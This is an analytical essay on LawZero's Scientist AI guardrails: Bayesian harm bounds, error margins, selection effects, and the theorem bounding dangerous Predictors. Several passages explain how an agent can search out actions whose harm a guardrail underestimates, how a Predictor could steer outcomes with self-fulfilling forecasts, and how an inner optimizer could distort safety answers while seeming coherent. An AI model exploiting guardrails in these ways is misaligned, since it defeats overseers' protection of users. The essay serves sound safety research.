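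In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a trained Predictor, although the page was incomplete and also omitted the July paper. The experiments it listed tested whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect changes to their own internal activations. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

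The evidence for the training methods comes from much smaller problems. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried GFlowNets and similar methods only on single-domain theories short enough for a network far smaller than a frontier model to generate, and that no one had yet shown how to scale them up. The 2026 paper suggests fine-tuning an existing language model with Scientist AI's objective and contextualized data as an intermediate experiment. This could show whether the objective improves accuracy, but not how quickly the intended Predictor, which would be trained from scratch, approaches the posterior.

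## How estimation error affects a harm threshold

A guardrail decides whether to allow an action by comparing its estimated probability of harm with a threshold. An error in the estimate changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. If the posterior is exact, theorems from 2024 can be used to keep the estimate from being too low. A guardrail that uses a trained network needs a limit on the error for the particular action under review, which a small average error does not provide. The problem gets worse when an agent chooses the action, because searching for actions with low harm estimates also finds those whose harm the network underestimates most.

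### Bounds based on a cautious theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how to bound the probability of harm under the true theory when that theory is unknown. The posterior average is not such a bound. In the three-theory example, it is 4.62%, but the probability of harm is 20% if theory 3 is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

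Their first result covers observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, then selects the theory with the largest product. After some finite number of observations, the selected theory's harm probability is never below the true one. This is because, with enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior probability than any other, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

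In the example the products are 0.0002, 0.006 and 0.04, so the rule selects theory 3 and returns 20%. But the theorem does not give the number of observations needed. If theory 3's posterior probability were 2% and the other two theories kept their one-to-three ratio, the products for theories 2 and 3 would be 0.0074 and 0.0040. The rule would then select theory 2 and return 1%, even with an exact posterior.

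The second result allows observations to depend on each other, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. It uses 1/P, where P is the true theory's posterior probability. When the true theory generates the data, 1/P never rises on average, so it is unlikely to grow very large. For example, if theory 3 is true, its prior of 0.2 means that 1/P starts at 5, and 1/P has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 100. In general, with probability at least 1 − ε, P never falls below ε times the true theory's prior.

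A guardrail can therefore keep every theory above a suitable cutoff and use the most pessimistic of them. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than ε times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept theories

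This bound holds at all times and for all actions at once. In the example, an α just under 0.01 gives 95% confidence if theory 3 is true. All three theories stay in the set, and the guardrail reports 20%. A weaker version of the bound divides the largest product by ε times the true theory's prior, which gives 0.04/0.01 = 4 here. That limit is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Keeping several theories also helps when they fit the data equally well. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when a sensor records it. Both fit equally well while the sensor works, and a small enough α keeps both. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

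### The same rules with a theory missing

The network that dropped theory 3 gives the three theories weights of 0.25, 0.75 and 0. Either rule then selects theory 2 and reports a 1% probability of harm instead of 20%. Giving theory 3 a small weight may not correct this, because the product rule selects theory 3 only if its weight is above about 3.6%, and the second rule with α = 0.01 does so only if it is at least 1%.

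A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic theory is more sensitive to omitted theories than one that averages. Suppose again that theory 3's exact posterior probability is 2%. Dropping it lowers the average harm from 1.16% to 0.775%, but with α = 0.01 it lowers the most pessimistic estimate from 20% to 1%. Total variation distance limits the error in an average, but even a tiny distance can change which theories stay in the set. Conversely, if the network gives a 1% weight to a baseless theory that predicts certain harm, the guardrail will refuse the action.

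Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of kept theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They suggest using amortized inference to estimate the posterior and to find a cautious theory, and they list the effect of approximation error as an open problem.

### Assumptions about the true theory

Both bounds assume an exact posterior over a countable collection of theories in which the true theory has positive prior probability. The first bound also assumes that no two theories describe the same distribution.

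Countability excludes, for example, a continuous range of possible masses in which each exact value has zero prior. This is a mild restriction for Scientist AI, because theories written as finite strings are countable. The requirement to include the true theory is harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two wrong theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. Suppose the first gives heads a probability of 80% and the second gives it 20%. Ten more tails than heads makes the second theory about a million times as probable as the first, and ten more heads than tails does the reverse. Because the coin is fair, the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If an action causes harm when the next toss is heads, its true risk is 50%, but after enough extra tails the guardrail keeps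 only the second theory and estimates the risk at 20%.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, makes the same criticism more generally in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Kosoy argues that Bayesian guarantees generally cover only environments that match something in the prior. Kosoy's alternative uses a set of probability distributions and guarantees a minimum expected utility if the environment lies anywhere in the set. A set that allowed every bias from 20% to 80% would include the fair coin, and its worst case of 80% would be a valid but loose bound.

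In 2026 Bengio and colleagues defended the assumption by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or code. This makes it more plausible that some theory is correct, but it also lowers the correct theory's prior. If each bit halves the prior, a theory of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 95% guarantee then needs an α below 4 × 10⁻³², and a network would have to estimate posterior weights that small. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so the designer has to guess a lower limit. The 2024 paper suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, which might avoid requiring one theory that models everything correctly.

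### What caution costs with an exact posterior

The 2024 paper tests the rules on a small problem with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden list. If a reward exceeds a limit, the device explodes and the episode ends. There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the agent can calculate its beliefs directly. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 for each setting.

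When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the posterior. Since each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

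The threshold also affects how often explosions occur. With a limit of 10% per action, they were common even when the guardrail was given the hidden list. If 25 actions each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

### Adding a margin for the network's error

The 2026 paper adds a margin to account for approximation error. If the network's output is within δ of the posterior and below the threshold minus δ, the posterior must be below the threshold. With a 1% threshold and a δ of 0.2 percentage points, the guardrail would allow only outputs below 0.8%. Claim 4.18 states the rule for any interval and assumes that the error on a deployment query stays within δ with probability greater than 1 − β.

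The rule needs values for δ and β, but the paper gives no method for calculating either for a trained network. The paper says that computing power controls δ, which follows from the convergence assumption discussed earlier. A wrong guess can allow an action that should be refused. The network without theory 3 outputs 0.775%, which passes the 0.8% limit although the posterior figure is 4.62%. Its error is 3.845 percentage points, and a margin that wide would put the limit below zero, so the rule would refuse every action.

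Like the convergence assumption, a small β guarantees little about dangerous actions in particular. If β is 0.1% and 1,000 of a million queries concern actions above the threshold, the guardrail could miss nearly all of those actions without violating the assumption.

The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. It withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. The guardrail therefore needs two estimates, one for releasing and one for abstaining, and if each can be off by up to δ in log-odds, their difference can be off by up to 2δ. A bound on the error in probability does not easily convert to a bound in log-odds. Reporting 0.1% instead of 0.3% is an error of 0.2 percentage points but about 1.1 in log-odds, because the odds differ by a factor of about three.

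### What a small average error permits

Suppose a test finds a mean absolute error of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. The estimator could still be off by 0.05 on 2% of queries and exact on the rest, because 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. It could then estimate a 5.5% risk of harm as 0.5%, and up to 20,000 queries in a million could have errors that large.

The average error is not enough to set a usable margin either. With a 1% threshold, the margin δ must be below one percentage point, or the guardrail will refuse every query. If δ is half a percentage point, up to 20% of queries could have errors larger than δ with the same mean error.

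Some averages are more informative about large errors. A root-mean-square error of 0.001 would limit errors of 0.05 or more to at most 0.04% of queries, because squaring gives large errors more weight. If the average KL(exact posterior ‖ estimate) is 0.0001 nats, the estimator can report 0.5% when the exact posterior probability is 5.5% on at most 0.12% of queries. Measuring any of these averages requires the exact posterior on the test queries, and none of them limits the error on one chosen query.

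### Why an agent meets larger errors than a random test

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, each with a 5% chance of causing harm. The network estimates the log-odds of harm for each action with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The lowest of the 1,000 errors will be about −1.62 on average. The true log-odds are −2.94, so the lowest estimate will be about −4.56, a probability of 1.0%.

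In a random test of the same network, the average size of the errors would be 0.4 in log-odds, a quarter of the error on the agent's chosen action, and the errors would be as likely to be too high as too low. Only about one estimate in 2,100 would fall below 1%. Yet there is a 38% chance that at least one of the agent's 1,000 actions passes a 1% threshold, and a 99% chance with 10,000 actions. An agent that needs only one approval can keep proposing variations until one gets a low enough estimate. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find such loopholes.

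*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that a decision-maker who picks the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. With three equally good options whose estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85 (*Optimizer's curse*, online reference entry). The effect doesn't depend on normal or independent errors. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it for decisions that minimize an estimated cost, using the fact that the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages.

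Selecting the option with the best estimate leads to less disappointment when the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007) found this again when they recalculated their original figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. In the agent's case, suppose the true log-odds vary around −2.94 with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of 1,000 estimates is then about 0.14%, and that action's true risk is typically about 0.29%. The network underestimates the risk by a factor of two instead of five, because the lowest estimate now reflects a safer action as well as a large error.

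An exact posterior would not have this problem. The 2024 bound holds for all actions at once, so it covers whichever one the agent picks. Also, if the prior is right, actions to which the posterior assigns a 1% chance of harm cause harm 1% of the time, even if the agent used the same data to choose them. The agent can exploit only the network's error in approximating the posterior, or a mistake in the posterior itself.

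### Wider margins and the safe actions they refuse

A designer who knew the distribution of errors could set a margin that allowed for selection. Suppose the network's errors still have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and the designer wants at most a 1% chance that any of 1,000 dangerous actions gets past the guardrail. The table shows how low the limit must be, and how often the guardrail would refuse a safe action with a true risk of 0.5%.

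| Protection | Highest estimate allowed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No margin, 1% threshold | 1% | 8% |
| Against 1,000 actions with 5% risk | 0.62% | 33% |
| Against 1,000 actions with 2% risk | 0.24% | 93% |
| Against 1,000 actions with just over 1% risk | 0.12% | 99.8% |

In this example, clearly dangerous actions can be blocked without refusing too many safe ones, but enforcing the threshold exactly would mean refusing nearly every safe action of this kind. The calculation also assumes that the designer knows the size and shape of the errors on the actions the agent will consider.

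Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction instead, which moves each estimate toward the average for similar options. In the example where true risks vary, moving every estimate a fifth of the way toward the average log-odds turns the misleading 0.14% into the correct 0.29%. The right amount depends on how much the true risks and the errors vary. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction for selection in experiments also depends on whether the goal is to correct all the estimates, correct the selected one or minimize regret. For a guardrail, correcting the selected action's estimate is the most relevant goal.

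### Setting the threshold from known violations

Another approach, conformal calibration, sets the threshold using actions already known to be harmful, so it does not require the exact posterior. The threshold is chosen to keep the expected share of missed violations below a target. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this method to guardrails for AI agents that use tools. The method requires exchangeability, meaning that violations in deployment must be statistically interchangeable with those used for calibration. An agent that searches for violations the guardrail will approve breaks this condition.

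Ray tested 23 models as judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. With a target of missing at most 5% of violations, the procedure made every judge block everything. The small sample alone forces this result, because splitting 35 violations in half leaves 17 or 18 for calibration, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, even for a perfect judge. With a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of compliant instructions. Certifying a miss rate of one in a million would take almost a million known violations.

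Ray also shows that, for any given information about an action and any tolerated miss rate, a guardrail must block some minimum share of safe actions. No rule, ensemble or added layer that uses the same information can do better. Better training can bring a network closer to this minimum, but lowering the minimum requires more informative evidence about the action.

### Learned error estimates and ensembles

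A second network could estimate the first one's error for each action, so that the guardrail applies a wide margin only to actions with unreliable estimates. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for nine tenths of actions and 1.5 for the rest. If the guardrail used a single margin wide enough for the unreliable tenth, it would refuse practically every action with a 0.5% risk. With separate margins that give similar protection against actions with a 5% risk, it would refuse only about 10% of the actions with a 0.5% risk.

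The second network is hard to train because it needs examples with a known exact posterior. These are available only for small problems, but the network's estimates must remain accurate on much larger ones. An agent can also search for actions on which both networks are wrong. The 2026 paper proposes an error estimator for adjusting the guardrail's threshold but does not build or test one.

Ensembles reduce the errors that differ between networks. If four networks have independent errors, averaging their log-odds halves the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25. The lowest of the 1,000 averaged estimates is then about 2.3% instead of 1.0%, so a 1% threshold almost certainly blocks all the actions with a 5% risk. The threshold also refuses fewer actions with a 0.5% risk, about 0.3% of them instead of 8%. However, the ensemble requires training and running four networks.

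The result of that calculation depends mostly on the networks' errors being independent. If half of the error variance is common to all the networks and differs from action to action, the lowest average is about 1.4%, and adding networks cannot raise it above about 1.7%. Using the highest of the four estimates instead of their average is more cautious, but with independent errors it means refusing 29% of the 0.5% actions.

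### Abstaining and handing over control

A guardrail that abstains when its estimate is uncertain loses any benefit the refused actions would have had. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an output is the conservative choice, and say that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis. They also say that for an agent, the system needs a safe default action or policy to fall back on.

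*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) analyses one such fallback, in which the agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing look risky. The paper proves that the agent's total shortfall relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than time, so its average shortfall approaches zero. It also proves that the agent's own optimizing policy will not trigger any event with a short enough description before a mentor has. Both results use a universal Bayesian prior, which no computer can evaluate exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

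## The argument that imperfect predictors are rarely dangerous

A guardrail's safety margin depends on a limit on the network's error, and nobody can yet calculate one for Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues (2026) also make a safety argument that needs no such limit. They accept that training may end with an imperfect Predictor, but argue that its errors are very unlikely to combine in the particular way that large-scale harm requires. Their central theorem is correct, but its bound is the product of two numbers that nobody has measured, and the argument that they are small is weakest when many errors share one cause.

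### What makes a Predictor dangerous

The designer first specifies a harmful event H, for example that the system has copied its weights to an outside server. The residual risk of a Predictor Q is the amount by which deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers:

a(Q) = logit P(H | deploy Q behind the guardrail) − logit P(H | never answer)

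Here logit means log-odds, and a negative difference counts as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) is above A_safe, a limit the designer chooses. For example, suppose A_safe is 1 and H has a probability of 0.1% when the system never answers. A Predictor is then dangerous if deploying it raises that probability above about 0.27%.

P is the exact posterior, so the definition measures risk as a perfect Bayesian would estimate it from the dataset, which may differ from the real-world risk. The definition also treats a Predictor that causes harm by mistake as no less dangerous than one that causes the same harm through a hidden plan.

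The argument also requires the exact posterior to stay within the limit when deployed behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that would add 0.001 or more to the log-odds of H, and the system releases 10,000 answers that each add 0.0005. Every answer passes, but together they add 5, which raises the probability of H from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues say each deployment needs its own argument connecting the limit on single answers to the total risk. Without one, even the most accurate Predictors could be dangerous.

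### The theorem and its proof

The training loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible losses into narrow bands of equal width. Predictors in the same band have about the same total error but can make their errors on different queries.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band, at any step. Theorem 5.26 of the paper states that, after any number of training steps,

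probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To prove this, let ν_t(B) be the probability that the Predictor is in band B after t steps. The total probability of danger is a sum over bands:

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ ν_t(dangerous | B) ν_t(B)

The definition of C_bad implies that ν_t(dangerous | B) is at most C_bad times the band's dangerous fraction at initialization, and that fraction is at most R_shell. Each band's term in the sum is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell × ν_t(B). The band probabilities sum to one, so the whole sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

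For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that a training run produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. This bound does not apply to the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

The proof is simple algebra once C_bad is granted. The paper formally requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never produce a Predictor that random initialization could not. Even a training process that always produced dangerous Predictors could meet both conditions. The bound, C_bad × R_shell, would then be at least one, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds one.

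LawZero's announcement describes the chance of a dangerous Predictor as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The paper gives no value for either factor, and it presents the claim that R_shell is small as a conjecture that nobody has formally established for specific scenarios. The theorem gives the same bound at every training step, so it does not show that a more accurate Predictor is safer. The announcement's conclusion that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety depends on the separate argument about convergence to the posterior.

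### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training does not directly select for dangerous Predictors. A complicated harm is hard to cause by accident, and an optimizer could find it reliably only with feedback on whether it was getting closer. The design removes that feedback by banning training signals that depend on the consequences of releasing an answer. The ban also applies to choosing between saved versions of the network, so developers could not keep the version whose forecasts turned out best after release. They could use the observed outcomes only by adding them to the dataset for a later training run.

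The paper also expresses this idea as a symmetry. Take any relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a future fair coin. Let σQ be the Predictor that answers each query as Q would answer the relabelled one. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the two alike:

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

The loss must also be the same for Q and σQ. The exact posterior does not change under these relabellings, because it depends only on the prior and past data.

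One of the paper's examples shows how the symmetry can prevent steering. A marker moves left or right along a number line, and the released forecast sets the probability of a step to the right, within a range of 25% to 75%. Any forecast in that range becomes accurate once released, so accuracy alone doesn't stop a Predictor from steering the marker. It could push the marker toward +5 by forecasting 75% when the marker is below 5 and 25% when it is above. The mirror image of this strategy pushes the marker toward −5. An invariant Predictor must equal its own mirror image, so it cannot steer toward +5.

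It could still push the marker toward 0, which is its own mirror image. More generally, the protection depends on how many symmetries turn the harmful event into a different event with the same prior probability. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this, and many real harms have no obvious counterpart of this kind.

The paper requires the training process to be invariant, but does not require the Predictor to be invariant at every step, because a partly trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues say even this requirement is strong and difficult to test from behaviour. They leave for future work exactly how the requirement relates to the ban on consequence-based signals.

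Even with invariance, training could also raise the dangerous fraction by accident. Without any signal about consequences, training might remove errors on other queries first and leave nearly all the remaining loss on the safety-relevant ones.

### Ten thousand errors at once

The case for a small R_shell is that a Predictor can err on a vast number of queries, most of them unrelated to H. To bring about H, it must underestimate risk on many particular queries while staying accurate enough elsewhere to remain in its band.

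Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. They suppose that harming each user takes 100 risky replies, and that the guardrail must wrongly approve all of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

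They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors with the whole pattern, regardless of how the errors are related.

The fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is tiny almost entirely because the argument assumes the errors are independent. If one Predictor in a million had a single fault that caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction would be at least 10^−6. Each individual error would still occur in about 1% of Predictors, so measuring errors one at a time would not reveal the difference. A random sample of 100,000 Predictors would have a 90% chance of containing no Predictor with the fault.

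One such fault would be losing theory 3, which would make the Predictor underestimate the risk of every action that is harmful mainly according to that theory. Another could defeat a guardrail that compares the estimated harm with and without releasing an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, but the system withholds this answer because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would cause harm. A Predictor that modeled chemistry accurately but ignored the effect of its own answers would estimate the same harm whether or not the answer was released. The difference would always be zero, so a guardrail with any positive threshold would release every answer.

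This second fault also weakens one of the paper's reasons for optimism about initialization. Bengio and colleagues note that networks can start with all their probabilities near 50%, far from the low harm estimates that a dangerous Predictor might need. But if every estimate is near 50%, the difference in estimated harm between releasing and withholding an answer is near zero, and the guardrail will release most answers. Releasing an untrained network's answers might do no harm because they would contain little useful information, but a near-zero difference would matter more in a network that had learned chemistry.

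Research on random networks gives another reason to doubt that the errors are independent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes evidence that the probability of a network with random weights computing a given function falls roughly exponentially as the function's complexity grows. A rule such as "releasing an answer never changes the risk" is much simpler than 10,000 unrelated errors, so it should be far more common than a calculation that assumes independence implies.

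The same tendency supports part of the safety argument. A Predictor that was accurate except where errors advanced an elaborate plan would be complex and therefore rare. A simple fault may also raise the loss enough to exclude a Predictor from the low-loss bands, if the training objective gives the affected queries enough weight. The argument is therefore more convincing for elaborate deception than for a simple blind spot on queries with little weight.

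### Hidden inner optimizers

A network trained only to predict might develop an inner optimizer, a learned process that pursues a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors does not matter, because an inner optimizer could bring about H only by making the Predictor depart from the posterior on the queries that matter to the guardrail. They expect Predictors with the necessary pattern of errors to be rare in every band.

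They also expect the design to make such a process easier to detect. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes long-term plans harder to carry out. The Explainer has to state the hypotheses behind an answer, and the loss penalizes probabilities that contradict each other. However, they acknowledge that a network might contain beliefs that never appear in its explanations. Their remaining concern is an optimizer that gives coherent explanations while distorting safety-critical answers.

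Their reply usefully avoids the need to define or detect a goal inside the network. But an inner optimizer could be a common cause of thousands of coordinated errors. Multiplying the probabilities of separate errors does not show how rare inner optimizers are, or whether training makes them more common. If planning ability helps a network predict, training might favour networks that have it, even without rewarding any harmful outcome.

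### A separate bound for each loss band

The main theorem can give a useless bound even when danger is rare, because it combines the largest dangerous fraction with the largest increase, and these may come from different bands. Suppose there are two bands:

| Band | Dangerous at initialization | Increase from training | Dangerous after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 1 in 100 | 1× | 1 in 100 |
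| Low loss | 1 in a billion | 1,000× | 1 in a million |

If training always ends in the low-loss band, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is one in a million. But R_shell is 0.01 and C_bad is 1,000, so the theorem's bound is 10.

An appendix to the 2026 paper therefore bounds each band separately. After t steps, the dangerous fraction of band B is at most

exp( K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B )

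- d_B Ψ_B measures how rare dangerous Predictors would be if the band's Predictors were spread evenly. d_B is roughly the number of possible queries.
- N_H(B) is the number of different error patterns that could bring about H.
- K_B^μ allows for random initialization favouring dangerous Predictors more than an even spread would.
- K_B(t) allows for training raising the fraction by favouring some visible feature, such as a small gradient, that dangerous Predictors happen to share.

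Bengio and colleagues expect the negative term to be far larger than the others because of the number of queries. They work out a special case in which a Predictor's errors form a point on a high-dimensional sphere, with roughly one dimension per query. A Predictor is dangerous only if a large enough share of its total squared error falls on the queries critical to H.

Suppose 10,000 of a billion queries are critical, and danger requires them to have twice the average squared error. The formula then limits the dangerous fraction to about 10^−839, before accounting for the other terms. The exponent is about 1,930 nats, or 0.19 nats per critical query. If training made each of the 10,000 errors about 21% more likely, independently of the others, the combined increase would cancel that factor.

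In this example, increasing the number of queries to a trillion while keeping the same 10,000 critical ones barely changes the exponent. The exponent grows in proportion to the number of critical queries, and Bengio and colleagues expect ln N_H(B) and K_B(t) to grow at up to the same rate. The huge number of possible queries therefore doesn't guarantee that the negative term is the largest.

A low loss reduces the limit much more. If danger requires 100 times the band's average squared error, the limit falls to about 10^−785,000, or 181 nats per critical query. If danger requires only the average error, the formula gives no useful limit. The geometric argument is therefore strongest for Predictors that are already accurate on most queries.

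According to the paper, the negative term can also collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions, where a Predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. Queries with little weight in the loss create such directions. The design sets a minimum for the total weight of all safety-relevant queries, but the particular 10,000 that matter for one harmful event could still have very little weight.

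### Errors outside the argument's scope

The definition of a dangerous Predictor covers harm from any cause, so the safety argument excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes only through its choice of H. If a single ordinary mistake could cause H, the theorem would still hold, but many imperfect Predictors might be dangerous and R_shell could be too large for a useful bound. The argument that R_shell is small applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones.

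The theorem therefore does not bound ordinary finite-training error. A Predictor can be far from the posterior on many queries without being dangerous, as long as its errors do not raise the risk of H above the limit.

If the Predictor is missing a theory, its errors may not be independent, even though it has no goal. It underestimates risk on every query where that theory predicts harm. If these errors raise the risk of H enough, the Predictor is dangerous by definition. The argument that coordinated errors are rare gives little reassurance here, because a single omission produces all of them.

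The theorem also covers only a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether several Predictors would remain safe when they interact.

### Why random initializations cannot measure R_shell

R_shell is a fraction of randomly initialized Predictors, so at high losses we might be able to estimate it by generating many of them and counting the dangerous ones. But random networks almost never reach the low losses of trained ones.

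*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates that random initialization has about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a network within 0.01 nats of KL divergence of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. That figure covers only the region around one trained network, while a loss band includes many others, and the method tends to underestimate the region's size. But the band could be enormously more probable and still be impossible to sample directly.

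The same difficulty appears in much easier tasks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random networks until one classified every training example correctly. According to Pakman and colleagues, these experiments used only two classes and at most 32 examples because the computation required rises quickly with more classes or examples. Guessing 32 two-way labels by coin flips would get them all right about once in four billion attempts.

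A large sample of untrained Predictors would therefore measure the dangerous fraction mainly among networks with almost no predictive accuracy. These networks might rarely be dangerous, but only because their answers would be of little use. The theorem depends on the fraction among networks accurate enough to be deployed.

### The proposed tests and the closest experiments

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. They suggest trying to refute the claim that R_shell is small by recording the losses of many random initializations and independent training runs, then searching adversarially for dangerous Predictors in narrow loss bands, especially those where training tends to end. Finding many dangerous Predictors would be evidence against the claim, but finding none would not prove that R_shell is small, because the search might have missed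 them.

Even if a search found a hundred dangerous Predictors, it might not establish the size of R_shell, because it wouldn't show what fraction of the band they make up. Estimating that fraction requires a sampling method with known probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting methods from statistical physics.

One candidate is the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible settings of a network's weights. It keeps a running estimate of how many settings produce each result and becomes less likely to revisit results it has found to be common. Rare results therefore appear about as often as common ones, and the running estimate shows how rare they are. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) used the algorithm to estimate how many settings give each loss in networks whose weights have only two possible values.

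Pakman and colleagues extended the method to count networks by training accuracy and test accuracy together. This is the closest existing analogue to measuring the dangerous fraction at a fixed loss, with poor performance on new images standing in for danger. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 two-valued weights and learned to classify digits or clothing from 30, 300 or 600 images. Gradient-trained networks generally did better on new images than typical networks that fitted the same training images perfectly, but this advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew.

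The result shows that training can change which networks are typical even when the fit to the training data stays the same. The number of networks falls steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so the clearly better networks that training finds must be rare among those with an equal fit. Training finds them without using the test images. This weakens the inference that C_bad must be small because training receives no direct signal about danger. Still, the experiment does not show that C_bad is large, because danger may not be as closely related to what training rewards as good performance on new images is.

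Other results suggest the effect depends on the network's design. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. They proved that randomly guessed solutions generalize better as the model gets deeper, and found a sharp contrast between deep and wide models. A value of C_bad measured on one architecture might not apply to another.

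Scherlis and Belrose found some support for the idea that networks with hidden faults are rare. They compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to fit its training images but perform badly on a separate set. The faulty network occupied a smaller region of weight space by the end of training, although it had occupied a larger one for much of the run. They measured the region around each network but did not measure what fraction of networks at a given loss are faulty.

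For Scientist AI, the appendix to the 2026 paper suggests testing whether gradients, curvature or other features available to the optimizer can predict which Predictors in a band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. Accurate predictions would suggest that training could raise the dangerous fraction substantially. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an attempt at this test or the wider search for dangerous Predictors.

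Repeated training runs could test the product C_bad × R_shell without measuring either factor. If 1,000 independent runs produced no dangerous Predictor, the chance of producing one would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million runs, again with no dangerous Predictor. The testers would also have to recognize a dangerous Predictor, but the definition depends on the exact posterior probability of H, which nobody can compute for a system of this kind.

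## What an outside party can check after training

Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem depends on two numbers that nobody can compute directly, so someone who did not train the Predictor would need another way to check it. The checks available to them depend on what the developer lets them see. An outsider who can only query the Predictor may find errors, but usually cannot put a useful limit on those that remain. If the prior, likelihood and data are also available, finding one theory that the network overlooked can be enough to prove it wrong. Proving that the network is right is possible in principle, but generally requires computing the exact posterior.

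### Four levels of access

Each row of the table adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What it makes possible | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that return draws or decisions | Estimating how often common outputs occur | The probabilities of rare outputs |
| Output probabilities | Finding answers that contradict each other | The correct probabilities |
| Weights | Unlimited private testing and searches for bad inputs | The correct probabilities |
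| Prior, likelihood and data | Comparing any two hypotheses exactly | Usually the normalizing constant |

An outside party can prove that a network has errors, even without knowing the true posterior, by finding answers that contradict each other. For example, if a network gives a statement a probability of 30% and its negation 80%, the two add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong by five percentage points or more. Finding no contradictions doesn't prove that the network is accurate, because consistent answers can still be wrong.

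Even with all the weights, an outside party cannot compute the error without knowing which model the network was meant to fit, because the error is a distance from a posterior that depends on the prior and likelihood. The Gaussian encoder with slope 0.4 is 1 nat from the exact posterior at x = 10 when the prior and noise variances are both 1. But if the prior variance were 5/6 and the noise variance 5/4, the same encoder would be exactly right for every x.

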